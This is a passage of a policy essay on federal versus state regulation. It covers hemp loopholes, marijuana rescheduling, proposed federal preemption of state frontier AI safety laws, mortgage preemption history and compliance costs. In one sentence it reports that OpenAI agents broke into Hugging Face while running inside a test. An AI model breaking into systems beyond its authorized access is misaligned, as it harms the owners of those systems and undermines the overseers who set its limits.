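- Food makers could use the weight of the food. A gummy with a dry weight of 5 grams could contain 15 milligrams of delta-9 THC and stay at 0.3 percent. In Colorado, a licensed marijuana shop can sell only 10 milligrams in one serving.
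- Growers could sell flower rich in THCA, an acid that turns into delta-9 THC when someone lights it. Sellers treated this flower as hemp if it contained little delta-9 before burning.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) argued that compounds such as THC-O were still illegal, but several federal courts rejected this, according to NORML's *Federal Ban on Non-Organic Hemp Cannabinoids Takes Effect* (2026). NORML campaigns for legal marijuana, but it also wants rules for hemp products, and says most are unregulated and many vary in quality.

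This was regulatory arbitrage based on a legal definition. A seller could change which law applied by changing the source of the THC, without moving its business or finding a lenient regulator. A licensed marijuana company had to stay inside one state, test every batch and pay tax under section 280E, which barred it from deducting its rent, while a hemp company could deduct rent and mail similar gummies to customers across the country. The Farm Bill also barred states from blocking hemp shipments that passed through them.

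States reacted differently. In 2022 Minnesota legalized hemp edibles and drinks with up to 5 milligrams of THC per serving. California banned hemp food and drinks with any detectable THC in September 2024. The Texas legislature voted for a ban in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. That year, federal appeals courts let Arkansas and Virginia enforce strict hemp laws, so the Farm Bill did not stop a state from banning sales to its residents.

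Such a ban was hard to enforce. A state can inspect the marijuana shops it licenses, but it struggles to stop parcels from online sellers in other states. In October 2025, attorneys general from most states asked Congress to fix the definition of hemp. State officials usually defend their authority against federal rules, but here they asked for one because the product could cross their borders.

### How Congress narrowed the definition

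Congress responded quickly, rewriting the definition of hemp in a November 2025 government funding law. Senator Mitch McConnell of Kentucky, who had championed hemp's legalization in 2018, also pushed for the change. The new definition closes each of the main gaps by counting total THC, including THCA, toward the 0.3 percent limit, excluding compounds that the plant cannot make, and limiting finished products to 0.4 milligrams of THC per container.

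The last limit is much stricter than the old definition, under which a bag of twenty of the 5-gram gummies could contain 300 milligrams of delta-9 THC, 750 times the new limit. Products with far less THC also exceed the limit. NORML points out that the ban would probably disrupt a new Medicare and Medicaid pilot program that gives some patients access to hemp products with up to 3 milligrams of THC.

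Congress gave the industry one year to prepare, until November 12, 2026, and the industry spent much of that year lobbying for more time. *Trump Just Delayed the Hemp Ban* (Hasse, 2026) reports that on September 2, 2026, President Trump signed a delay that moved most of the restrictions to December 11, the day government funding was also due to run out.

Only part of the ban therefore took effect in November. *First Phase Of Renewed Federal Hemp Product Ban Takes Effect* (Angell, 2026) reports that on November 12 it became illegal for companies to make or sell hemp products containing compounds that the cannabis plant cannot produce. NORML gives THC-O and HHC as examples. The first phase probably does not cover delta-8 THC, because the plant makes tiny amounts of it, even though nearly all the delta-8 in shops is made chemically. Gummies with natural delta-9 also stayed legal for the time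 being.

Hemp farmers from 13 states asked Congress to stop the rest of the ban, which was still due to take effect on December 11 (Angell, 2026, *Hemp Farmers Plead With Congress To Delay THC Product Ban*). The Veterans of Foreign Wars had made a similar request in November. Senators Tim Sheehy and Amy Klobuchar have introduced a bill to regulate hemp products instead (Cannabis Business Times, 2026, *US Senators Finalize Plan to Rescue Hemp Products From Ban*). Congress could still delay the ban again in the next funding law.

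Congress took seven years to correct a few words in a definition, and by then farmers, shops and veterans' groups had an interest in keeping the old wording. The episode also weakens the usual argument that uniform federal rules prevent arbitrage, because the loophole was in a federal statute and opened in every state at once. A similar mistake in one state's marijuana law would have affected mostly that state.

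### What the April 2026 order changed

The Justice Department (2026) announced on April 23 that it was moving some marijuana from Schedule I to Schedule III, which also includes ketamine. The order applies to marijuana in products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and marijuana covered by a state medical license. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche used a power to schedule drugs in line with international treaties, which let him skip the usual lengthy procedure.

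A state license does not make a medical marijuana business legal under the order until the business also registers with the DEA. The process relies on the state for almost everything:

1. The company sends the DEA its state medical license, which counts as conclusive proof that it may operate under state law.
2. The DEA must register the company unless doing so would be against the public interest or a drug treaty.
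3. The company follows its own state's rules on packaging, security and disposal, and adds a federal warning label where one applies.
4. If the state suspends the license, the federal registration stops automatically.

Companies that applied within 60 days could keep operating while they waited, and the order directed the DEA to try to decide those applications within six months. Because a 1961 treaty requires governments to buy the whole marijuana crop, growers also have to sell their harvest to the DEA at a nominal price they set, say one dollar. The DEA immediately sells it back for the same price plus a fee.

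The order preserves the patchwork by basing federal requirements on each state's rules. A package that satisfies Ohio's rules is good enough for the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) in Ohio, even if Florida would reject it. This defers to the states more than the GENIUS Act's similarity test does. The order expects states to stop marijuana from reaching illegal markets, keep records and inspect businesses, and the DEA says that existing medical programs, taken as a whole, already do this well. The surveys of pesticide rules and inflated labels suggest that the programs do it less well than the DEA says.

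Registration has not been automatic in practice. In November, Angell's site, Marijuana Moment, reported that the DEA was rejecting medical businesses in multiple states.

Companies benefit most from the change in their taxes. Section 280E applies only to drugs in Schedules I and II, so medical license holders should now be able to deduct their expenses. If the marijuana shop in the earlier example were purely medical, its federal tax would fall from $420,000 to $105,000. The Treasury Department also plans to offer relief for past years. Many shops serve both patients and recreational customers, though, and will have to work out how to divide their rent between the medical and recreational sides of the business.

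| Product | Federal status in early December 2026 | Does 280E apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Medical marijuana under a state license | Schedule III; sellers need DEA registration | No |
| Recreational marijuana | Schedule I | Yes |
| Hemp products with natural THC, within the 2018 limit | Not a controlled drug; most lose hemp status on December 11 | No |
| Hemp products with compounds the plant cannot make | No longer hemp since November 12 | Probably |

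The order also leaves the state markets closed to each other. The Congressional Research Service explains that federal law separately prohibits putting an unapproved drug into interstate commerce, and the FDA has not approved marijuana itself. A registered grower in Oregon still cannot supply a registered dispensary in Washington. But the order could affect the residency cases. A state will find it harder to argue that the dormant Commerce Clause doesn't protect medical marijuana because the market is illegal when the federal government is registering the companies in it.

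In their *Petition for Review* (2026), Smart Approaches to Marijuana, a group that opposes legalization, and a drug-testing trade association asked the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to set the order aside. The DEA has held a separate hearing on moving all marijuana to Schedule III. *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reports that the parties had filed their final briefs by early November and were waiting for the judge's decision.

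Full rescheduling would end the 280E problem for recreational shops too, but it would not make them legal. Selling marijuana for recreation would remain a federal crime, and the mandatory minimum sentences for large quantities would not change. Only Congress can create a legal national market for recreational marijuana. The House has passed legalization bills more than once, most recently in 2022, but the Senate has passed none.

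## Attempts to replace state AI law with a federal rule

Congress took seven years to close the hemp loophole, but it moved much earlier on AI. In May 2025, before any state had passed a frontier safety law, the House of Representatives voted to block state AI laws. Members of Congress and the White House have tried several more times since. No federal statute had displaced a state AI law by early December 2026, but the proposals have become narrower, and the recent ones include federal safety rules.

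### The moratorium and the defense bill

The first attempt was a ten-year moratorium in the 2025 budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions (Bullock, 2025, *AI Federalism*). This included laws on software that screens job applicants as well as laws on frontier models.

Supporters tried to save the moratorium in the Senate by renaming it a "temporary pause", exempting generally applicable laws, tying it to federal broadband money and, at one point, cutting it to five years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

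Congress had sometimes barred state rules without replacing them, as it did with airline fares in 1978. Bullock objects that the moratorium was far broader than any such law. The airline statute left states free to regulate airport zoning, pilots' licenses and liability for damaged luggage. He writes that if Congress had passed a similar moratorium in the early days of electricity, the federal government would have ended up licensing electricians and deciding which towns should bury their power lines.

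In November 2025 Republicans tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but this attempt also failed. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) blames the White House for the attempt. Lori Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat who later co-wrote two federal AI bills.

Bullock recognized that the next attempt would have to be different because an ordinary bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster. Republicans would need seven Democrats, who would want real federal AI policy in return. He thought a deal was unlikely, but there was a bipartisan draft within seven months.

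### The executive order and the Colorado suit

In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump told the attorney general to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered too burdensome, and he threatened to withhold some broadband grants from states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI rules but let states keep some authority, including over child safety and their own purchases of AI.

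Since an executive order cannot preempt state law, this one could only make a state law expensive to keep.

The order singled out Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which was about discrimination, not catastrophic risk. The act required companies that made or used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to avoid biased results. According to the order, this requirement might force models to give false answers. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, and the Justice Department joined the suit in April 2026.

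Colorado then replaced the act with SB 189. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the new law's requirements as less onerous and friendlier to business. Federal pressure may have contributed to the change. But legislators had already postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order and the lawsuit, so they might well have weakened it anyway.

No federal suit seems to have challenged the frontier laws of California, New York or Illinois. These laws would be harder to challenge than Colorado's act because they mostly require companies to publish and follow their own plans.

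### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, released a House discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would have required frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and hire licensed outside auditors. It would also have given the federal AI testing center $100 million a year and the power to license those auditors. In exchange, it would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model".

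Rep. Lori Trahan's office argued in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would "elevate" leading state rules on transparency, audits and whistleblowers to nationwide standards.

The three-year ban caused the most controversy, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, and nobody could say exactly which state laws it would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could preempt several, including all three frontier laws. Some commentators thought it would preempt only the frontier laws. Bullock disagreed, and his argument depends on two words.

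No earlier preemption statute used the phrase "specifically regulating", so courts had no direct precedent. The phrase is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law that referred to AI, but broader than "expressly regulates" in the federal spam law, which covers only state laws that name the forbidden subject. Bullock expected judges to look at what a state law does in practice. For example, in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down part of a California ban on selling certain pork because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do.

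Suppose a state requires chatbot operators to keep their chatbots from encouraging self-harm. The law does not mention model development, but if an operator can comply only by retraining the model, a court could treat the law as a rule about development and strike it down.

Bullock therefore thought the draft would almost certainly displace several laws that have little to do with catastrophic risk:

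- Colorado's SB 189;
- a Texas law that, among other things, bans developing AI in order to produce child sexual abuse material;
- a California law, AB 2013, on disclosing training data;
- some of California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

He was less sure about chatbot laws such as Idaho's.

The draft divided Democrats who favored compromise from those who wanted sweeping regulation, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). The House Democrats' AI commission complained that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". A safety group objected that the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

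### Bullock's case for narrower preemption

Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI anyone had proposed, but thought passing it unchanged would do more harm than good. He wants the federal government to eventually do most of the regulating of frontier AI, because serious risks to national security will need expertise and legal powers that states lack.

Illinois's audits are his best example. Like cannabis laboratories, auditors chosen and paid by their clients have a reason to compete by being lenient. The Illinois law requires "demonstrated competence" but gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules. A federal agency could license auditors, set minimum standards for them and remove any who did bad work. He also points out that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a cursory framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand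 a better one.

He proposes one-to-one preemption. If Congress creates federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, it should displace state rules on only those subjects. It could address other subjects later, once it had decided how to regulate them. He argues that Congress and the states divided authority over airplanes, electricity, railroads and the internet in this gradual way because nobody could have foreseen at the start which problems would be local.

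He most wants to protect laws that states have not written yet, which a three-year ban would block. The three frontier laws are modest, and he expects that states would pass stronger ones between 2027 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny.

One weakness in this argument is that it relies on Congress legislating again. Congress passes few major laws, so a developer facing a bad state law in 2028 could wait years for relief. Bullock acknowledges this and concedes that premature state rules can also be hard to undo. But Congress would be just as slow to repair a bad federal law as to override a bad state one. If it can probably act only once, that is a reason to displace less state law.

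### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on July 23, 2026. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte promised a uniform national standard that would "prevent a patchwork of state regulations". In the same release, Trahan praised the bill for giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

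The preemption clause in section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) prevents states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the clause targets statutes like California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

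This is close to what Bullock had asked for, and he endorsed the bill. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI audits, also endorsed it and credited the bill's "narrower preemption" in a statement published by Capitol Releases.

| State requirement | Would section 9 displace it? |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and transparency reports | Yes, if they count as "new" obligations |
| Incident reports to state agencies | Yes, on the same condition |
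| Illinois's yearly audit | Yes, on the same condition |
| Ownership filings and fees in New York and Illinois | Unclear |
| Whistleblower protection in California and Illinois | Apparently not |
| Consumer protection and nuisance suits | No, if the laws behind them apply generally |
| Laws protecting minors from AI harms | No |

The bill does not define "new," which could cause trouble. The word might cover any duty that federal law does not already impose, in which case Illinois could not require a report within 72 hours if the federal deadline were later. Or it might cover only duties that states create after the act passes, in which case SB 53 would survive. The summary supports the first reading, and so does the ban on enforcing laws as well as adopting them. But a judge could decide that Congress should have named the laws it wanted to displace.

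*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protections, because an employee could then report a danger to the government and lose their job. State protections therefore matter more. They seem to fall outside all three areas, so employees in California and Illinois would probably keep them, but New York's frontier law has none.

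The federal bill is stricter than the state laws in some ways. Unlike the state laws, it would require a report when someone steals a model's weights or a developer loses control of a model, even if nobody is hurt. The largest developers would need an outside organization to judge whether their safeguards were good enough, while Illinois's auditors only check compliance. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, initially for up to 45 days.

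The bill would also make that emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. On June 12 the administration had used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public.

There are gaps where the bill would remove a state duty and put nothing in its place. Its definition of a large frontier developer depends on three years of spending as well as revenue. Consider two invented companies that have each trained a frontier model:

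| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue last year | $600 million | $40 million |
| Revenue over three years | $1.5 billion | $60 million |
| AI development spending over three years | $800 million | $2 billion |
| Large developer under state law? | Yes, above $500 million a year | No |
| Large developer under the FRONTIER Act? | No, spending is below $1 billion | Yes |

Company A would no longer have to publish a safety framework, while Company B would have to publish one for the first time. The federal test is probably better overall, since a well-funded laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has many customers. But states could not restore the requirement for Company A.

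The gaps could also grow, because the bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If training became so efficient that a dangerous model needed fewer than 10^26 operations, the Under Secretary could not extend the rules to its developer without a new law.

Timing is also a problem. Large developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and hire auditors, but Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would apparently displace the state rules immediately. Section 9 covers much less than the June draft, but it has no end date, while the June draft gave states their authority back after three years.

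### From a ceiling to a floor

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and neither appears to have voted on it. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections.

On November 19, Trahan released revisions that would make the bill's requirements a minimum that states could exceed, instead of a maximum. Illinois could then keep its audits, and New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. In her December essay, she adds that outside evaluators would work inside the largest AI companies and that developers would have to report near misses. The government could order specific corrections, or pause a model whose developer had not done enough about catastrophic risk.

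Trahan attributes the update to months of feedback and rapidly changing risks, but the election probably mattered at least as much. She writes that the July bill "once felt like the best we could hope for" in a Republican Congress, and a member who expects to be in the majority has less reason to trade away state authority. A federal floor would give up the uniformity that Obernolte wanted from the start, so Trahan may lose her main Republican partner.

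Also on November 19, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents it as a broad safety measure. Its effect on the states will depend on wording that an outline can leave undecided, as the arguments over "specifically regulating" and "new" show.

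| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Federal rules in exchange | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all AI-specific laws, for ten years | None | Removed by the Senate |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly | None | Justice Department joined the Colorado suit |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on model development, for three years | Transparency, audits, incident reports | Discussion draft |
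| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties in three areas, with no end date | The same, plus emergency orders | In committee |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Stricter state rules would survive | Adds embedded evaluators and near-miss reports | Proposed |

All pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the agenda, but they will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) predicts that the elections won't end the patchwork but could bring a federal standard. Either party can now block the other's preferred version, so state laws will probably remain in force through much of 2027.

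### Who wants which rule

The White House has argued mainly that state rules would slow American companies and help China. Trahan replies that California's frontier law has been in force since January and the state still has many of the leading AI companies. That is weak evidence, because the law is less than a year old and requires little that those companies weren't already doing. It does suggest that a transparency law like this is not the threat to American AI that some opponents described.

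The administration's position has also shifted. After Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking, officials began to talk about balancing innovation with safety. They set up a voluntary program, led by the National Security Agency, to test models before release. Federal safety rules are therefore more plausible under President Trump than they were in 2025, but they might not leave states free to add more.

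Developers generally want one set of requirements but have disagreed about the terms. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI bills. That June, while the Senate was considering the moratorium, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt without a federal standard to replace state law. A large company has reason to prefer a federal ceiling because it would lower compliance costs and leave only one legislature to persuade, but only the lower costs benefit the public.

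State officials of both parties have defended their authority. In May 2025, forty attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium, and insurance commissioners asked Congress to exempt their field. To win state officials' support, the FRONTIER Act would let attorneys general receive reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. A state could not sue a company over violations for which the Justice Department was already suing it.

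Safety groups also want federal standards, but as a minimum that states can exceed. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The signers ranged from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund to Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies. That range helps explain why broad preemption keeps failing, since blocking state chatbot laws angers groups that might have accepted a deal limited to frontier models.

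Free-market institutes, such as the R Street Institute, usually start from the national market. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, has proposed a deal in which Congress would preempt some kinds of state law and require slightly more transparency than the states do. Bullock considers this a good starting point. A libertarian who accepts federal transparency rules and a safety advocate who accepts narrow preemption disagree fairly little, mostly about whether states can add to the federal rules.

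### Whether Congress usually waits for a patchwork

In a 2025 Carnegie paper, Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress usually stepped into earlier national markets after state laws had multiplied, and replaced those laws with a federal rule. Three of their cases fit this pattern well.

California set the country's first tailpipe standards in the 1960s. Carmakers feared that other states would write their own, and in 1967 Congress barred states from setting standards for new cars. It made an exception for California, which could set stricter standards with federal permission. In 1977 Congress let other states copy California's standards, so carmakers faced at most two sets.

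The history of food labeling fits the pattern best. During the 1980s, states policed food companies' health claims more actively while federal regulators were doing less. In 1990 Congress required nutrition labels on most packaged food and stopped states from requiring different ones.

Genetically modified food fits less well. Vermont, the only state with a labeling law in force, required labels from July 1, 2016, and Congress displaced that law within a month. The Department of Agriculture did not finish the replacement rules until December 2018, and companies did not have to comply until January 2022, so Vermont shoppers went more than five years without a mandatory label. The FRONTIER Act would create the same kind of gap, though its deadlines would limit the gap to about a year for frameworks and audits.

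So one demanding state law, without many conflicting ones, can prompt Congress to act if companies cannot easily make a separate product for that state. Congress passed a replacement statute in all three cases, but such a statute can have no practical effect for years.

The pattern is also weak evidence of how often Congress acts, because it comes only from cases in which Congress did act. States have licensed money transmitters separately for decades, and Congress has never replaced those licenses.

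The 2025 moratorium departed from the pattern in two ways. It came before there was much of a patchwork and, unlike the later bills, it offered no federal rule to replace state law.

In September 2025 Fu and Phillips-Robins found little divergence among state AI laws. That finding has held up well for frontier safety because New York and Illinois copied most of California's text. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of their differences forces a developer to build a different model for each state.

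Other state AI laws vary more, largely because they address different problems. For example, a Texas ban on certain abusive images does not conflict with a California rule on disclosing training data. Counting such laws together makes the patchwork look worse than it is for any one company.

The frontier laws may not stay this similar. Trahan reports that California will soon certify independent evaluators who work with AI developers, that New York's governor wants to build on the RAISE Act, and that Massachusetts lawmakers are considering how far to go. If California and Illinois each required developers to use auditors approved by that state, a developer might have to pay for the same inspection twice. That would be the first expensive duplication in frontier law, and it would justify federal action better than anything states had done by September 2025.

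### The warning from mortgage lending

Federal preemption can also remove protection when the federal regulator does less than the states it displaces. The main example is the OCC, the regulator of national banks, in the years before the 2008 financial crisis.

North Carolina passed a law against predatory mortgages in 1999, and other states followed with limits on fees, prepayment penalties and loans that borrowers could not afford. Georgia's 2002 law was one of the strictest. In 2003 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) decided that Georgia's law did not apply to a national bank operating there. In January 2004 the agency preempted all state laws that would "obstruct, impair, or condition" national banks' lending. It also claimed almost exclusive power to supervise these banks, so state officials could not step in if the OCC was lenient.

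The OCC's own rule prohibited banks from lending mainly on the foreclosure value of a home without regard to whether the borrower could repay. But the rule was a general standard, while the state laws set specific limits, and its effect depended on how firmly the agency enforced it.

*Partial Deregulation and Competition* (Di Maggio, Kermani and Korgaonkar, 2019) measured the effects of preemption by comparing national banks in states that had predatory lending laws with national banks in states that had none. Preemption changed the rules only for the first group, and those banks significantly increased their use of prepayment penalties, which make it costly to leave a bad loan. Preemption also led their competitors to offer riskier mortgages in places where national banks had a large market share, even though state law still applied to those competitors.

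The OCC also had a financial motive to make national charters attractive, since it is funded by fees from the banks it supervises. JPMorgan Chase and HSBC both moved from state to national charters in 2004, though they may have had other reasons for moving.

Congress reversed much of this in 2010. It narrowed the OCC's power to preempt state consumer laws, ended preemption for national banks' subsidiaries, and created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose rules generally allow stricter state laws.

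Defenders of the OCC reply that national banks made only a small share of subprime loans. Many of the worst loans came from mortgage companies that states licensed and could have stopped, so state authority did not guarantee good supervision. They can also point to Georgia, where one state's law did disrupt a national market. The original law exposed investors who bought mortgages to large liabilities. In early 2003, a major credit rating agency refused to rate securities containing Georgia loans, and the legislature amended the law within weeks.

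The reply is right that preemption did not cause the financial crisis, but it does not rebut the narrower finding that national banks made riskier loans once the state rules no longer applied to them. Preempting those rules was harmful in this case because the OCC did not replace them.

The FRONTIER Act avoids some of the OCC's mistakes. Congress itself would make the decision to replace state law, the federal duties would be more detailed, and state attorneys general could enforce them. State enforcement is the most important of these safeguards, because states could still sue if the Justice Department did nothing.

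But the Commerce Department would write many of the rules that attorneys general could enforce. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. If the department wrote weak standards for frameworks or licensed undemanding auditors, the states would have little to enforce. Trahan's revisions would let them write stronger rules of their own, which the July bill would not allow.

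## Where the three histories fit frontier AI and where they do not

The mortgage warning comes from an industry with thousands of lenders, while frontier AI has a handful of developers. Money transmission, insurance and cannabis are also imperfect comparisons, since each resembles frontier AI in some ways but not in others. Six features matter most to these comparisons.

| Feature | Money transmission | Insurance | Cannabis | Frontier AI |
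|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rule binds | Whole firm for reserves; in-state business for licenses | Whole firm for solvency; in-state business for prices and sales | Activity inside the state | In practice the whole firm for safety duties; each state wants its own filings |
| Regulated firms | Hundreds, many of them small | Hundreds of life insurers alone | Many, from single shops to multistate companies | A handful, most of them very large |
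| Can a firm move risk on paper? | Partly, through banks and delegates | Yes, through captives | No, but hemp sellers could change the legal category | Not the danger itself, but a model can fall outside a definition |
| Who suffers from a failure | Customers | Policyholders, then other insurers and taxpayers | Mostly users | Potentially anyone |
| Who coordinates the states | CSBS | NAIC | Nobody with comparable influence | No permanent body |
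| Federal stance | Punishes firms that lack a state license | Leaves regulation to the states, on conditions | Bans recreational sales but tolerates state markets | Has no safety statute; the White House opposes state laws but has restricted some models itself |

Money transmission is the closest match to frontier AI in how one state's rule changes what a company does in other states. A transmitter holds safe assets against everything it owes because at least one state requires it, and a developer that writes a safety framework for New York will follow it in Ohio too. A cannabis grower can ignore every state's rules except its own state's, so we learn little from cannabis about how one state's safety rule affects other states, but a good deal about testing laboratories and badly drafted definitions.

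Frontier AI differs most from the three histories in that a model can harm people in states where it isn't offered. New York protected some of its residents from FTX US by keeping the company out. Keeping a model out of New York would do little for New Yorkers if someone in another state used it to make a pathogen. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside a test, not serving a customer in any state. A state that wants to protect its residents from such events has to change what the developer does everywhere, so it will want rules that apply to the whole firm.

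Cannabis also differs from frontier AI because states allowed something that Congress banned, and they could do so by declining to help federal agents. States with frontier AI laws require more than federal law does, and those requirements depend on courts being willing to enforce them. Congress could therefore end those laws by statute much more easily than it could end a cannabis market.

### What the same bill means to two companies

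The cost of complying with several states has two parts. One is a shared core, *C*, which is work the company does once, to the standard of the strictest state. The other is whatever each state wants separately, such as a filing, a fee or a visit from its examiners. If state 1 adds *a*₁, state 2 adds *a*₂ and so on, then

total cost = *C* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ.

If another state copies an existing law, it adds only its own *a*, but if it passes a stricter law than every other state, it raises *C*, and the company pays for that increase everywhere.

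Here are two companies with invented figures, chosen so that both pay the same total.

| Per year | Payments start-up | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | $530,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Separate demands of each state | $30,000 | $200,000 |
| Number of states | 49 | 3 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Revenue | $4 million | $600 million |
| Total as a share of revenue | 50% | 0.33% |
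| Share of revenue saved if the separate demands disappeared | 37% | 0.1% |

The start-up would probably never open in most states. The developer would hardly notice the cost, even though its revenue of $600 million is near the bottom of the range for companies with the heaviest duties. If all fifty states copied the frontier laws and each added $200,000, the developer's total cost would rise to $11.4 million, or 1.9 percent of revenue. This would be wasteful but would not put the company out of business.

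Critics of state AI law usually focus on start-ups. The R Street Institute argues that differing definitions and paperwork will hurt "Little Tech" most, and it cites an estimate that Colorado's original AI Act would leave the state with 40,000 fewer jobs by 2030. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* also argues that large companies can handle many different state laws but start-ups without much capital cannot. This argument is strong against laws like Colorado's, which covered any business using AI to hire or lend, but weak against the frontier laws, because their $500 million revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the heaviest duties. A smaller company that trains a frontier model still has to publish a short transparency report and report incidents.

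The R Street Institute partly concedes the distinction in *AI Policy Contagion*, which describes the AI patchwork as several distinct patchworks, on subjects such as algorithmic pricing. A cost that arises in one patchwork is not evidence about another.

The model leaves out delay, which could matter more than everything in the table. Suppose a new release would raise the developer's revenue by a tenth, or $5 million a month. A one-month delay would then cost more than twice as much as a year of compliance in three states. New York's BitLicense imposed this kind of cost by requiring approval for new products. None of the frontier laws does so yet, but Anthropic has told California's governor that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). If several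 states gained that power, the cost of disagreement between them would no longer be small.

### Whether developers are using the differences

The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Approaches to AI Regulation Are a Patchwork* warns that state AI laws encourage "compliance arbitrage across jurisdictions" and may push investment toward friendlier places. A frontier developer could seek more lenient treatment in at least five ways, some of which would work much better than others.

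Moving headquarters would do very little to help a developer avoid these laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reads all three as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which in effect means every major developer in the world. The Illinois statute supports this reading for most duties. It ties the filing requirement to activity in the state but puts no territorial limit on the framework, audit or incident duties. A court would still look for some connection with Illinois, and paying users there would probably be enough.

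A developer in Texas therefore has the same duties as one in San Francisco. No frontier developer is known to have moved to escape these laws. A foreign developer, however, may be legally subject to them but have no office or bank account in the United States that a state could reach.

Withholding a model from a strict state has better precedents. Kraken and others left New York over the BitLicense. PYMNTS's *Consumers Pay the Price as State Regulation Fractures FinTech Scale* reports that prominent companies offering workers early access to their wages have paused service in some states that treat the advances as loans, or left them. A developer could block New York users by location and keep its staff and computers elsewhere. But California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the country's people, and many of the developer's business customers would have users there too.

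Developers did withhold models in 2026, but because of federal action. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved, and Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline after a federal directive. No developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from a single state because of that state's frontier law. These laws require little that developers were not already doing, so they give developers little reason to leave.

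Staying under a threshold is a more promising way for a company to avoid the rules. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three models above the threshold of 10^26 operations in May 2026 and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. The fifteen could be models that developers kept small on purpose, but they could just as well be efficient models or models whose developers hadn't disclosed enough for a good estimate. The three models above the threshold all came from xAI and OpenAI, and it would be surprising if Anthropic and Google had trained nothing as large.

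The laws count later fine-tuning toward the computing threshold, which closes the simplest way around it. If a developer used 7 × 10^25 operations to train a model and another 4 × 10^25 to fine-tune it, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26 and the model would be covered. It is less clear whether the laws cover distillation, the training of a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model might need only 2 × 10^25 operations of its own. New York's first text covered distilled models, but legislators removed that provision before the law was final. The developer of the large model would keep its general duties, but it might be able to release the small one without a transparency report.

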